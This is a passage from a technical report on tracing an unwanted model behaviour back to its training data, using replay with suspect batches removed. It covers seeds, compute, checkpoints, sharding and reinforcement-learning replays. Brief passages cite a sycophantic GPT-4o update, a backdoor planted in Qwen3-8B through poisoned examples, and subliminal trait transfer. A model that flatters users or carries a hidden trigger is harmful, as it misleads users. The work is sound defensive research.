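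The main reservation is that training has to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change to an example's weight should roughly double its effect on the output. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training routines often lack this property and can give infinite metagradients, so they had to modify the routines. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often sufficient to train for a few hundred steps first and measure the effects of only the data that come afterward. This fits with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive early in training, and is encouraging for batches used long after pre-training. However, the sensitive checkpoints in Liu and colleagues' small model came well after the first few hundred steps.

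The examples in a suspect batch probably resemble one another more than a random 1% of the data would, so they may interact more, and the sum of their separate effects may predict their combined effect less accurately. An investigator could test whether the effect scales with the examples' weight by replaying the run once more with the suspect examples at half weight. If the effect on the behavior is about half as large, it is less likely to be an accident of how training amplifies small changes.

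MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model, for each output that an investigator wants to explain. A removal replay takes less compute and is exact, so it is better for a single suspect batch. MAGIC is more useful when there are many suspects. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one output's metagradient predicts how removing any subset of the data would change that output. An investigator could use it to score every batch in the log and then replay the run without the few that score highest. The same paper describes an attempt to approximate the metagradients of many outputs together, which would reduce MAGIC's largest demand for compute.

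*LoRIF* also gives direct evidence that the content of removed data can matter much more than the removal itself. It ranked 232,585 blocks of text by their estimated effect on GPT-2's predictions for a given passage. Retraining the model without the 128 highest-ranked blocks raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) on that passage by 0.87. Retraining without the 128 lowest-ranked blocks lowered it by 0.07. Both figures are averages over ten passages and three seeds. Each removal took out the same amount of text, less than 0.1% of the data, so the large difference must come mainly from what the blocks contained.

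### How many seeds an average needs

To measure the average effect of a batch, developers can train pairs of models, one with the batch and one without, and give both members of each pair the same seed. If the differences have a standard deviation of s across n pairs, the standard error of their average is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Suppose the batch raises a flattery score by 0.5 points on average, and the differences within pairs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single pair would then show the batch lowering the score about 40% of the time. With 64 pairs, or 128 training runs, the standard error is 2/8 = 0.25 points, so the effect is two standard errors from zero, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance. An effect of 0.25 points would need 256 pairs to reach the same threshold.

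Sharing a seed helps only if the two runs stay similar. Suppose the scores of individual models have a standard deviation of 1.41 points. If the two models in a pair diverge so much that their scores are uncorrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 2, as in the example. If their scores have a correlation of 0.9, that standard deviation falls to 0.63, and seven pairs are enough. When training is sensitive to small changes, measuring the same average can therefore take nearly ten times as many pairs.

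Two runs that start from the same saved checkpoint share their initial weights, but they can use the later data in a different order. Changing the order alone may be enough to estimate how much runs vary by chance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compared the final losses of language models with 300 million weights, training five models for each source of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order changed, and 0.0072 when only the data order changed.

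Measuring the effect of removing single examples takes many runs, even for a small model and a small training set. *LoRIF* used 2,550 GPT-2 runs over 50 seeds, with only 1,024 training sequences. The runs used deterministic kernels and no dropout. Removing an example shortened its microbatch from eight rows to seven without moving any later data. *LoRIF* measured every model's loss on 487 passages and averaged each effect over the seeds. The estimates from its own method had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method. Most of the gap between 0.40 and 1 probably comes from errors in the estimates, but some may come from seed noise that remains even after 50 runs, since removing one example in a thousand has a small effect.

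Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much such noise lowers a correlation. If researchers retrain R times on each subset of the data, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}},$$

where λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. They estimated λ for three tasks. The last two columns, calculated from the formula, show the highest correlation that a perfect prediction method could reach.

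| Task | λ | Best possible with 1 run per subset | With 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT on question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For the image classifier, more than three quarters of the variation in a typical output came from the seed rather than the choice of data. A method could therefore get a mediocre score on this task even if it predicted the average effect of the data perfectly. The two language models had much less seed noise, and they may be closer to a model that developers update after release. However, λ should be larger for a small suspect batch than for large random subsets, because removing less data usually has a smaller effect.

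Vary and colleagues also reduce the computation such evaluations need. They train with two seeds per subset, estimate the noise from the differences between the two runs, and correct the correlation for it. This reproduced the results of the usual five-seed procedure with two to five times fewer training runs. But the correction applies to a correlation across many subsets and doesn't make the measured effect of any one batch more precise, so an investigator with a single suspect batch still has to run the repeated pairs.

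### Different counterfactuals, different rankings

Even without noise, two exact calculations can disagree about which data mattered most. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that the influence of an example depends on three choices: how to measure the behavior, what to do to the example, and how training responds. Calculations that differ in any of these choices measure different quantities.

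In the one-weight model, removing the suspect 10 changes the final weight by 1.875, five times the 0.375 change from removing the 4 before it. But the two removals have the same effect on the model's error on a test point of 4. The original weight of 5.125 is 1.125 away from the test point. Without the 10 the final weight is 3.25, and without the earlier 4 it is 4.75, both 0.75 away.

Li and colleagues tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images. Its loss has a single lowest point, so random seeds could not cause disagreement and the researchers could compute most of the quantities almost exactly. They ranked 1,000 training examples by influence, changed one choice at a time, and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

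| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | τ | Pairs of examples in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Effect on the loss; effect on the model's raw score for an answer | 0.408 | 70% |
| Treatment of the example | Removing it; giving it substantially more weight | 0.771 | 89% |
| Training response | One gradient step; an estimate of full retraining | 0.043 | 52% |

One gradient step and full retraining ranked the examples in almost unrelated orders, which is a good reason to continue a replay to the final model instead of judging a batch by its immediate effect. The middle row is less worrying for this simple classifier, and the agreement rose to 0.980 when the extra weight was very small. In a small neural network, however, removal and reweighting gave nearly unrelated rankings. Such a network has many solutions, so some of that disagreement may come from how the researchers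 retrained it.

The choice of which behavior to measure also affects whether an investigation of a language model succeeds. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. This worked 80.9% of the time. They then used an attribution method to rank the training examples by their estimated effect on the model's score for the wrong answer. Retraining without the top 10% reduced the success rate to 5.3%, compared with 5.0% when they removed exactly the 500 bad examples. When the method used the loss on the model's written explanations instead, it did no better than chance at finding the bad examples.

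A replay produces two complete models, so an investigator can measure any number of behaviors and will probably find some that differ. The investigator should therefore choose a measure that captures the original complaint before running the replay. If users complained about flattery, the test should score flattery in the situations where they noticed it, since the average loss may hardly change.

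The removal rules discussed earlier are choices about how to treat the suspect examples, and keeping the later data as logged is a choice about how training responds. Two investigators who choose differently could both replay the same log exactly and still disagree about which of two batches did more harm.

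## Compute and storage across a long update history

A removal replay reruns all the training that followed the suspect batch, so the compute it takes depends mostly on how old the batch is. Suppose an update history has N updates, each taking c GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU working for an hour), and the suspect batch is the whole of update k. Starting from the checkpoint before that update, the replay skips update k and repeats the N − k updates after it:

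$$\text{cost of removing update } k = (N-k)\,c.$$

If a developer updates a model every day for a year and each update takes 8 GPU-hours, the year's training takes 2,920 GPU-hours. Removing day 300 means repeating the 65 updates after it, which takes 520 GPU-hours. The identity replay also repeats day 300, so it takes 528. The ten control replays suggested in the last section would take about 5,200 more, well over the total for the year's training. Slower reproducible kernels would increase all of these figures.

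Testing every day separately takes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(N-k)\,c = \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,c = \frac{365 \times 364}{2} \times 8 = 531{,}440 \text{ GPU-hours},$$

or 182 times the year's training. The total grows with the square of the number of updates, because a longer history means both more tests and longer ones. At the pace of Cursor's coding model, with about 1,750 versions a year, testing every update would take about 875 times as much compute as training did.

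Replays that remove different updates can run at the same time, but the updates within each replay must run one after another. If each daily update takes an hour on eight GPUs, then after a year, removing day 300's update takes nearly three days and removing day 1's takes about 15. Adding GPUs would speed up a single replay but would probably make it inexact.

### Suspect data scattered through the history

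Suspect data may not arrive in a single update. One person's labels or one website's pages may be spread over the whole year, and the replay then has to start before the earliest of them. Let the training run from 0 to 1, and suppose that m suspect examples fall at random positions. The probability that all of them come after a point x is (1 − x)^m, so the expected position of the earliest is

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^m \, dx = \frac{1}{m+1},$$

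and the expected share of training to replay is m/(m + 1). Abdullah X derives this share and gives values for 1, 20 and 203 positions: 50%, 95.2% and 99.5%. In the example, just 20 scattered examples would take about 2,780 of the year's 2,920 GPU-hours.

On Pythia 2.8B, the original run took 3,183 seconds, and the replay without a random 5% of the examples took 3,136 seconds. Leaving out the data saved almost no time because the replay had to cover nearly the whole run and still process the dummy examples.

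An investigator can reduce the compute needed by asking a narrower question, such as what the suspect examples from the last 30 days did. That replay takes at most 240 GPU-hours. But it can easily miss the cause, because a model that had already learned the behavior from older examples may show it with or without the recent ones.

### Storing the checkpoints

A checkpoint for replay is much larger than the model users run. In a common setup, each weight takes 14 bytes: 2 for the 16-bit copy used in most calculations, 4 for a 32-bit copy the optimizer changes, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. A checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights therefore takes about 98 gigabytes, and saving one before each of 365 daily updates takes about 36 terabytes. The first version of Abdullah X's study counts only 10 bytes per weight because it leaves out the 32-bit copy.

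The developer can save checkpoints less often and rebuild the missing ones by replay. If the nearest checkpoint is from a few days before the suspect update, the replay repeats those days of training too.

| Checkpoint saved | Number kept | Storage | Average extra replay (GPU-hours) | Total for removing day 300 (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 365 | 35.8 TB | 0 | 520 |
| Every 7 days | 53 | 5.2 TB | 24 | 560 |
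| Every 30 days | 13 | 1.3 TB | 115 | 752 |
| Only at the start | 1 | 0.1 TB | 1,456 | 2,912 |

Weekly checkpoints look like the best choice here. They take up about 31 terabytes less than daily ones and add an average of only 24 GPU-hours to each test. The developer should still keep a 32-byte hash of each day's state to check an identity replay day by day.

Engstrom and colleagues considered computing metagradients by running training backward from the final model, which would avoid the need for checkpoints. They decided against this approach, known as reversible learning, because even simple gradient descent can't generally be reversed, and reversible methods have problems with numerical precision.

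The first version of Abdullah X's study proposes recording which bits of the weights changed at each of the most recent steps. Flipping those bits back restores the earlier weights exactly, whereas subtracting a stored numerical change could introduce rounding errors. But each record is as large as the weights, or 14 gigabytes per step for the 7-billion-weight model, and compression typically saves only 10–40%. The optimizer state needs its own records. The method is practical for undoing the last few steps, but not for going back months.

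The log takes up very little space. If each daily update has 10,000 microbatches, a year of 32-byte records comes to 117 megabytes, about a thousandth of one checkpoint. The log is small because it contains only the choices that went into each microbatch, and the replay recomputes the gradients and weights. The tokenized training data take up more space. A daily update of 8 GPU-hours on H100s might process very roughly 270 million tokens with a model of this size. At 4 bytes per token, a year's data would come to about 400 gigabytes, or four checkpoints.

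### Finding when the behavior appeared

Before replaying anything, an investigator can test the existing checkpoints, which requires running the models but not training them. Suppose the model flatters users at the end of the year and didn't at the start. The investigator tests the model from the middle of the year. If it flatters users, the behavior appeared in the first half of the year, and otherwise in the second. Repeating this process, called bisection, narrows 365 days to one in at most nine tests.

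With weekly checkpoints, the developer can find the right week in six tests, then rebuild that week's daily models with an identity replay of up to six days, which takes at most 48 GPU-hours. Alternatively, the developer can store the 16-bit weights for the days between full checkpoints, which would add about 4.4 terabytes. The weights are enough because testing a model doesn't require its optimizer state.

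A developer can write the test after discovering the problem. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its other behavior tests generally looked good, though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. A developer in that position can write a sycophancy test and run it on old checkpoints to see whether the problem had been building for months.

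Bisection only works reliably if the behavior persisted once it appeared. Suppose flattery appeared on day 100, disappeared on day 150 and returned on day 300. The model from day 182 passes the test, so the search moves to the second half of the year and ends at day 300. The investigator never learns about day 100, although the data from that day may have made the behavior easier to bring back. Testing all 53 weekly checkpoints and plotting the scores is safer, and usually takes far less compute than even one replay. The plot also shows whether the behavior grew gradually, in which case no single day may be responsible.

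Even when the date a behavior appeared is clear, earlier data may have made the behavior possible. For example, data from day 120 might teach a model to guess users' political opinions, and data from day 300 might reward agreement with them. The flattery appears on day 300, but removing either day's data would prevent it. Earlier training can also hold a behavior back. OpenAI believes its April changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Bisection would have identified the April update but couldn't have separated the changes within it.

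### Removing several batches at once

If exactly one of several suspected batches is responsible for a behavior and the others don't affect it, removing batches in groups takes fewer replays than removing them one at a time. The first replay leaves out half of the suspected batches. If the behavior disappears, the responsible batch is in the half that was left out; otherwise, it is in the other half. Repeating this on the half that contains it identifies one batch out of 16 in four replays.

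Batches that duplicate or depend on each other break this assumption. Suppose a model scores 60 on flattery and would have scored 40 without batches A and B. The table shows three ways the batches could have produced the extra 20 points.

| How A and B combine | Score with A only | Score with B only | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
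| Their effects add up | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Either is enough | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Each needs the other | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If either batch A or batch B is enough to cause the flattery, removing them one at a time makes both look harmless. Searching by removing half the batches at a time also fails if A and B are in different halves, because the remaining half still causes the flattery. If each batch needs the other, the effects measured by removing each one separately add up to 40 points, twice the real total. The search then stops after finding one of the two batches, and the investigator doesn't learn that the other was also necessary.

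A group can also contain one batch that causes flattery and another that reduces it. Removing both may leave the score unchanged, so the group looks harmless.

For two suspect batches, the remedy is to run all three removal replays in the table. This quickly becomes impractical with more suspects, since ten batches have 1,023 combinations to remove. A reasonable compromise is to remove each batch alone, then all of them together, and then all but one, keeping a different batch each time. That takes 21 replays for ten suspects. Keeping a single batch shows whether it is enough by itself to produce the effect, which can reveal duplicates that removing one batch at a time would miss.

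### Experiments with whole stages removed

Zhang and colleagues trained models in three stages, each on different data, and removed entire stages from these short histories. One model learned to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, using 1,000 American images, then 1,000 Spanish, then 1,000 Vietnamese. Another learned to detect toxic comments, with each stage featuring a different religious, racial or gender identity.

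To remove a stage, they loaded the checkpoint from before it and went straight on to the next stage. They also reset the optimizer's momentum and restarted the learning-rate schedule, as a developer might when each stage is a separate training job. To skip a few bad steps within a single run, they left the momentum unchanged and kept advancing the learning-rate schedule through the skipped steps.

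The replay should handle optimizer state the same way the original jobs did. If every daily job started with a fresh optimizer, the replay should too, and the checkpoints between jobs need only the weights. That would cut each checkpoint in the example from 98 gigabytes to 28, assuming 32-bit weights. If the original jobs carried the optimizer state over from day to day, resetting it after the removed update would change the result for a reason unrelated to the suspect data. An identity replay with the same reset would reveal the mistake.

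The retraining was mainly meant to check the AA-Score, an estimate that needs less compute and that Zhang and colleagues calculate from gradients and optimizer states saved during training. The table gives the correlation between the estimated and actual effects of removing each stage.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair color in photographs of faces | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
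| Toxic comments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These correlations are across test examples, so they show how well the score predicts which examples a stage affected. An investigator choosing what to replay needs to rank the stages, which another experiment tests more directly. Zhang and colleagues divided the training of a hair-color classifier into ten stages and scored each one for how much it taught the model to associate hair color with gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages weakened the association, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage strengthened it. A similar test on toxic comments also matched the predictions. This is good evidence that the scores can help investigators choose which stages to replay, at least for small models.

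Calculating the scores took up to 1.8 times as long as training. Saving the information they require made training three to six times slower for the image classifiers, but only 10–20% slower when fine-tuning language models with small added sets of weights. This work is done once for all stages, whereas each replay tests only one removal.

The estimates should be least reliable for early stages. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error that grows exponentially with the number of steps after the start of the stage. The measured correlations follow this pattern for faces but not for X-rays, where the last stage has the lowest correlation. Good estimates would save the most computation for early stages, because early updates take the longest to replay.

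Scattered data are also a problem for the scores. In one test, the researchers added poisoned images to a classifier's training data. The scores clearly identified the affected batches when the researchers concentrated the images in a few of them, but no longer identified the source of the problem when they spread the images evenly across all batches.

### Keeping data apart from the start

Replay takes a lot of compute because every update changes the model that all later updates build on. Developers can avoid much of this compute if, from the beginning, they keep parts of the data separate.

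The best-known design is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Machine Unlearning* as a faster way to delete personal data. It divides the training data into S shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. It also divides each shard into R slices. Each model trains on its shard's first slice, then on the first two, and so on, and its weights are saved before each new slice is added. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the weights saved before that example's slice was added.

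In the best case, when the example is in the last slice, this is (R + 1)S/2 times faster than training everything again. With 20 shards and 50 slices, that is 510 times. On average, slicing saves much less, because the later rounds of training repeat all the earlier slices and take the longest. The expected share of a shard's training to repeat is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R},$$

so slicing can make an average removal at most 1.5 times faster. Together with the 20 shards, a single random removal would be about 30 times faster than full retraining.

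The measured gains were smaller because each test removed several examples, and these can be in different shards. Removing K random examples affects an expected share of the shards equal to

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K.$$

With 20 shards, 20 examples affect about 64% of the shards, and 60 examples affect about 95%. For 20 examples, this is still better than an ordinary replay, which repeats about 95% of training. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding loses its advantage once the number of removals exceeds about three times the number of shards.

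| Task | Examples removed | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 |
| House numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 |
| ImageNet, with 1,000 kinds of image | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 |

The ImageNet models lost so much accuracy because each was trained on too few examples of each class. The ImageNet figure is the drop in top-five accuracy, the share of images for which the right answer is among the model's top five choices. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduces this loss. When the researchers adapted an ImageNet model to a smaller set of images using ten shards, top-one accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower than without sharding.

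Later designs divide the data to fit the expected removals. *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey by Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), describes one called ARCANE, which gives each class of data its own model. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to removing a whole class of images. Bourtoule and colleagues also suggest putting data that people are likely to withdraw in separate small shards. A developer worried about bad behavior could likewise put data from a source it doesn't fully trust in its own shard, so that testing the source would affect only that shard.

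SISA is less useful for explaining why an ordinary model misbehaved. A sharded system is a different set of models, so removing data from it doesn't show what the same data did to the original. Each model trains on only one shard, so the system also lacks most of the interactions between training examples that may have caused the problem. Every request has to go through every model, which would be expensive with 20 large language models.

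Adapters are a more practical option for language models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the main model unchanged. The first version of Abdullah X's study proposes training a separate adapter for each group of data that may have to be removed. Deleting the adapter removes that group's influence without replay, as long as the main model stayed frozen and nobody merged the adapter into it. However, a small adapter can't change the model as freely as full training can.

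The adapters also have to be trained independently. If a developer trains adapter B while adapter A is switched on, B adjusts to A's effects, and those adjustments remain after A is deleted. Deleting A therefore repeats the error of subtracting the suspect step from the final weight in the one-weight example. To learn what the model would have been without A, the developer has to retrain B and every later adapter in order. This is another replay, though with much smaller checkpoints.

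## When later training data came from the model itself

In the examples so far, the data after the suspect batch came from outside the model, so removing the batch would not have changed it. Language models, however, often train on their own output. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The updated model then generates the next responses. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model. A suspect batch can therefore affect the final model both through the weights and through the data the model later generates.

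A frozen-log replay removes the batch but keeps all the later training data the original model generated after training on it. A regenerated replay also removes the batch, but the changed model generates its own later data.

The one-weight model shows the difference. Suppose its weight is 2.5 when the suspect point, 10, arrives. The model then generates the next data point itself, always as its current weight plus 1. As before, each step moves the weight halfway to the data point.

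| | Weight after the suspect step | Generated point | Final weight | Measured effect of the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 6.25 | 7.25 | 6.75 | |
| Frozen-log replay | 2.5 (step skipped) | 7.25 (from the log) | 4.875 | 1.875 |
| Regenerated replay | 2.5 (step skipped) | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 |

Both replays are exact, but the effect is twice as large in the regenerated replay as in the frozen-log replay. The difference grows if the model continues to generate its own data. Each generated point raises the weight by 0.5 in both the original run and the regenerated replay, so their weights stay 3.75 apart. In the frozen-log replay, each step moves the weight halfway to the same point as in the original run, which halves the gap between those two weights. After ten generated points, the effect in the frozen-log replay would be less than 0.004.

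### How later data preserve a batch's effect

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every response a language model generated during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained the starting model, from before this reinforcement learning, to imitate the saved responses, including the wrong ones. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model scored 71.9 percentage points below the fully trained one. After imitating only the last of the 1,000 batches of responses, it scored 0.9 points below. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come that close on school mathematics.

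With the batches in reverse order, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as training reached the responses from early in the original run. The model's ability depended mostly on which version of the original model had written the data it was currently training on.

If a developer trains a model to imitate its own earlier output, removing an early batch and replaying the rest of the log unchanged may show almost no effect, even if that batch started the problem. This is because the replayed model learns what it missed from the later responses, which are still in the log.

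Sheng and colleagues measured test scores, but behavioral traits can also pass from one model to another through generated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which a model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to name the cat as its favorite animal, although the data never mention cats. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the second model often became more likely to express either the first model's trait or a related one. An investigator could therefore read all the later data and find no trace of the suspect batch. The first paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common kind of adapter, so the effect may matter less when training changes all the weights.

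### How a frozen log can make training collapse

Imitation pulls the replayed model toward the model that wrote the data, but reinforcement learning can push it away. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, the average reward for a prompt, from each response's reward, so that training makes below-average responses less likely. When a model learns from its own fresh responses, the baseline has no effect on the average update. That is no longer true when another model wrote the responses. For a given prompt, Sheng and colleagues show that the update then works to increase

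$$w\,p\,\big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big].$$

Here π is the model that generated the responses, π⁺ is the same model restricted to its correct responses, and π̂ is the replayed model. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, p is the share of responses that were correct, and w is a weight that depends on the algorithm. The first term pulls π̂ toward the correct responses, and the second pushes it away from π. There is no push while π̂ and π are identical, but once they differ, it can drive them further apart at every step.

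A bit-exact identity replay avoids the problem because the two models never differ. Sheng and colleagues replayed their log without exact arithmetic and without removing anything. The mathematics score improved at first, then fell almost to zero by step 100. They also tried a common correction that reweights each token by how likely the replayed model was to produce it, relative to the original model. With this correction, the score followed the original run's until about step 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

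Once a removal replay leaves out the batch, its model differs from the original, usually by much more than rounding would cause. The replay could therefore collapse for reasons unrelated to the batch's content, and even a small mismatch may be enough. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with one program generating responses and another computing the updates, and the two programs gave the same tokens slightly different probabilities. The typical difference was 65–96% of the change from a single optimizer step. Accuracy on a mathematics contest fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, whereas the same training kept improving when the two programs agreed exactly.

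The control replays described earlier, which each omit a different random batch, would show whether removing any batch causes a collapse. Logging the probability of every generated token also lets the investigator measure how far the replayed model has moved from the model that produced the data.

### Rege's two effects

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines the two counterfactuals exactly. Both start from the record of training up to and including the suspect example. The replay effect keeps the rest of the log fixed, while the interventional effect lets the changed learner collect new data and averages the result over everything that could happen next.

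Rege varies the suspect example's weight in its own update, where 1 gives the original run and 0 removes the example. The rate at which this weight changes the final model's score has two parts:

$$\text{interventional effect} = \mathbb{E}\,[\text{replay effect}] + \sum_{c} \dot Q(c)\, F(c).$$

In the sum, c is one possible series of later data, F(c) is the final score after training on c, and Q̇(c) is how fast the probability of c changes with the suspect example's weight. If the later data don't depend on the learner, the sum is zero, so the two effects are equal on average. The replay part is an average over all the logs that could have followed, so a single frozen-log replay gives only one sample of it. In the one-weight example, removing the suspect completely gives a similar split, with 1.875 from the skipped step and 1.875 from the change in the generated point.

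Rege also proves that frozen-log replays cannot recover the second part in general. The proof uses a family of tiny learning problems in which the final model simply copies its last data point, which is either 0 or 1. The probability of a 1 is

$$\sigma(\gamma\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma\theta}},$$

where θ is the learner's state after the first example and γ differs between problems. In the original run θ is 0, so the last point is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever γ is. A frozen-log replay always ends at the logged point, again whatever γ is. But removing the first example changes θ to −1. If the learner then collects new data, the probability that it ends at 1 is 12% when γ is 2 and 88% when γ is −2.

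Someone could know the probability of every possible log and the result of a frozen-log replay on each, and still be unable to tell these problems apart. They would also need to know how the data would change with a different learner. The example is artificial, but the same information can be missing in real systems. A log of conversations with a flattering model doesn't necessarily show which questions people would have asked a blunter one. The theorem is less of an obstacle for an investigator who can still run the environment and observe how it responds to a different learner.

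### When the two effects have opposite signs

The replay effect can even be in the wrong direction. Rege shows this with a bandit learner, which repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. In one case, calculated from Rege's formulas, machine 1 always pays and machine 0 pays 95% of the time. The learner starts with a 25% probability of choosing machine 1. It chooses machine 1 and wins, which raises that probability to 50%. This first win is the suspect example. The learner then plays one more round, with a learning rate of 1.5.

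| | Probability of machine 1 before the second round | Average probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.25 raised to 0.50 | 0.511 |
| Frozen-log replay without the first win | 0.25 | 0.523 |
| Regenerated replay without the first win | 0.25 | 0.288 |

According to the frozen-log replay, the win made the learner slightly less likely to choose machine 1 at the end, but the regenerated replay shows that it made the learner much more likely to do so. The frozen log is misleading because the original learner chose machine 1 in half of the second rounds, while the changed learner would have chosen it in only a quarter. The learner divides each reward by the probability of the choice that earned it, to make up for choices it rarely tries. In the frozen-log replay, the changed learner therefore receives wins on machine 1 twice as often as it should and counts each one fourfold, while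 the original learner counted each one twofold.

A learning rate this high lets one win move the probability from 50% to 95%. A single step in language-model training changes probabilities far less, so a reversal within a few steps seems unlikely there. But small changes in the data have much more time to build up over months of updates.

### When the log is enough

In some cases an investigator can estimate the interventional effect without generating anything new. Rege proves that this is possible when the learner affects later data only through its choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original learner could have made every choice the changed one might make. This last condition is called overlap. We can then reweight each possible log by

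$$\Lambda = \prod_{s} \frac{\text{probability of choice } s \text{ for the changed learner}}{\text{probability of choice } s \text{ for the original learner}}.$$

In the bandit, logs in which the learner chose machine 1 get a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and the others get 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. Averaging the frozen-log results with these weights gives 0.288, the same value as regeneration gives.

Language models meet part of this description, because each token is a choice with a known probability. But the weights become extreme over long texts. If the changed model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the original did, the text's weight is about 21,000, and if each is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. The method also requires averaging over many logs, but a developer has only one log of the actual run. Overlap fails if the sampler never picks unlikely tokens, since the changed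 model may favor some of them. The method therefore works better for short stretches with small changes than for a whole update history.

A small learning rate also helps. For the bandit, Rege proves that the gap between the interventional effect and the average replay effect is at most

$$\frac{L_F\,(T-t)}{16\,c^3}\;\eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T}\eta_u,$$

provided the learner's probabilities stay between c and 1 − c and its learning rates η are small enough. T − t is the number of later rounds, and L_F is the steepest rate at which the score changes with the final probability. For a fixed number of rounds, the gap is of order η², while the effect of the suspect example is generally of order η. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore makes the gap about ten times smaller relative to the effect.

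But with a constant learning rate η and N later rounds, the limit is proportional to N²η². If you divide the learning rate by ten and train for ten times as many rounds, the limit stays the same. A small learning rate is therefore weak reassurance about a batch from a year ago, since many rounds may have followed it.

Accounting for the change in later data made little difference in experiments over two rounds of training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the influence of individual training samples on simulated robots, with and without that change, and compared the estimates with retraining that regenerated the later data. For a four-legged robot, the correlation with the retraining results was 0.192 with the change included and 0.191 without it. For a second robot, it was 0.218 either way. The researchers caution that the change may matter more in other settings, and two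 rounds is a very short history.

Their theory also predicts a modest gap, but it assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the sample, which may not be true of continual updates. They also use frozen data in a method that removes harmful samples and retrains on the rest. They limit this method to windows of at most five rounds and add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting, because longer windows create a severe mismatch between the data and the model.

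Rege describes a compromise that regenerates only part of the later training data. The changed learner influences the data for the next L rounds, after which the data follow the original learner's probabilities again. Setting L to zero gives the average replay effect, and extending it to the end of training gives the interventional effect. The error is the sum of the contributions from the omitted rounds, so the compromise works well when the batch's influence on later data fades quickly.

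### What regeneration requires

A regenerated replay requires much more than the log described earlier, because it has to rerun the whole process that produced the data, beginning with the random choice of each token. A good way to repeat those choices is to use a seed to generate a random number for each possible token, add it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and pick the token with the highest total.

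This method also keeps the two runs from differing more than necessary. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the changed model gives them 55% and 45%. With shared random numbers, the two models pick different words only 5% of the time, compared with 49% for independent draws. But once one word differs, all later words have a different context. A single regenerated replay therefore shows only one possible outcome for the changed model, and estimating Rege's interventional effect means averaging over many sampling seeds.

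The developer must also keep the prompts and the rule that selected them. Timing also matters because generation and training often overlap. LMSYS's *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that keeps generating new responses while the trainer works on finished ones. In a run with a 744-billion-weight model, the weights generating responses were an average of 1.7 steps behind the trainer. The software can also retry some responses and discard others as out of date. A log for regeneration should record every retry and discard, and which version of the weights generated each part of a response.

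The changed model's responses will have different lengths and finish in a different order. A reasonable rule is to keep the original schedule anyway, so that each optimizer step trains on responses to the same prompts, generated by weights of the same age. Otherwise the result would also include the effect of the new timing.

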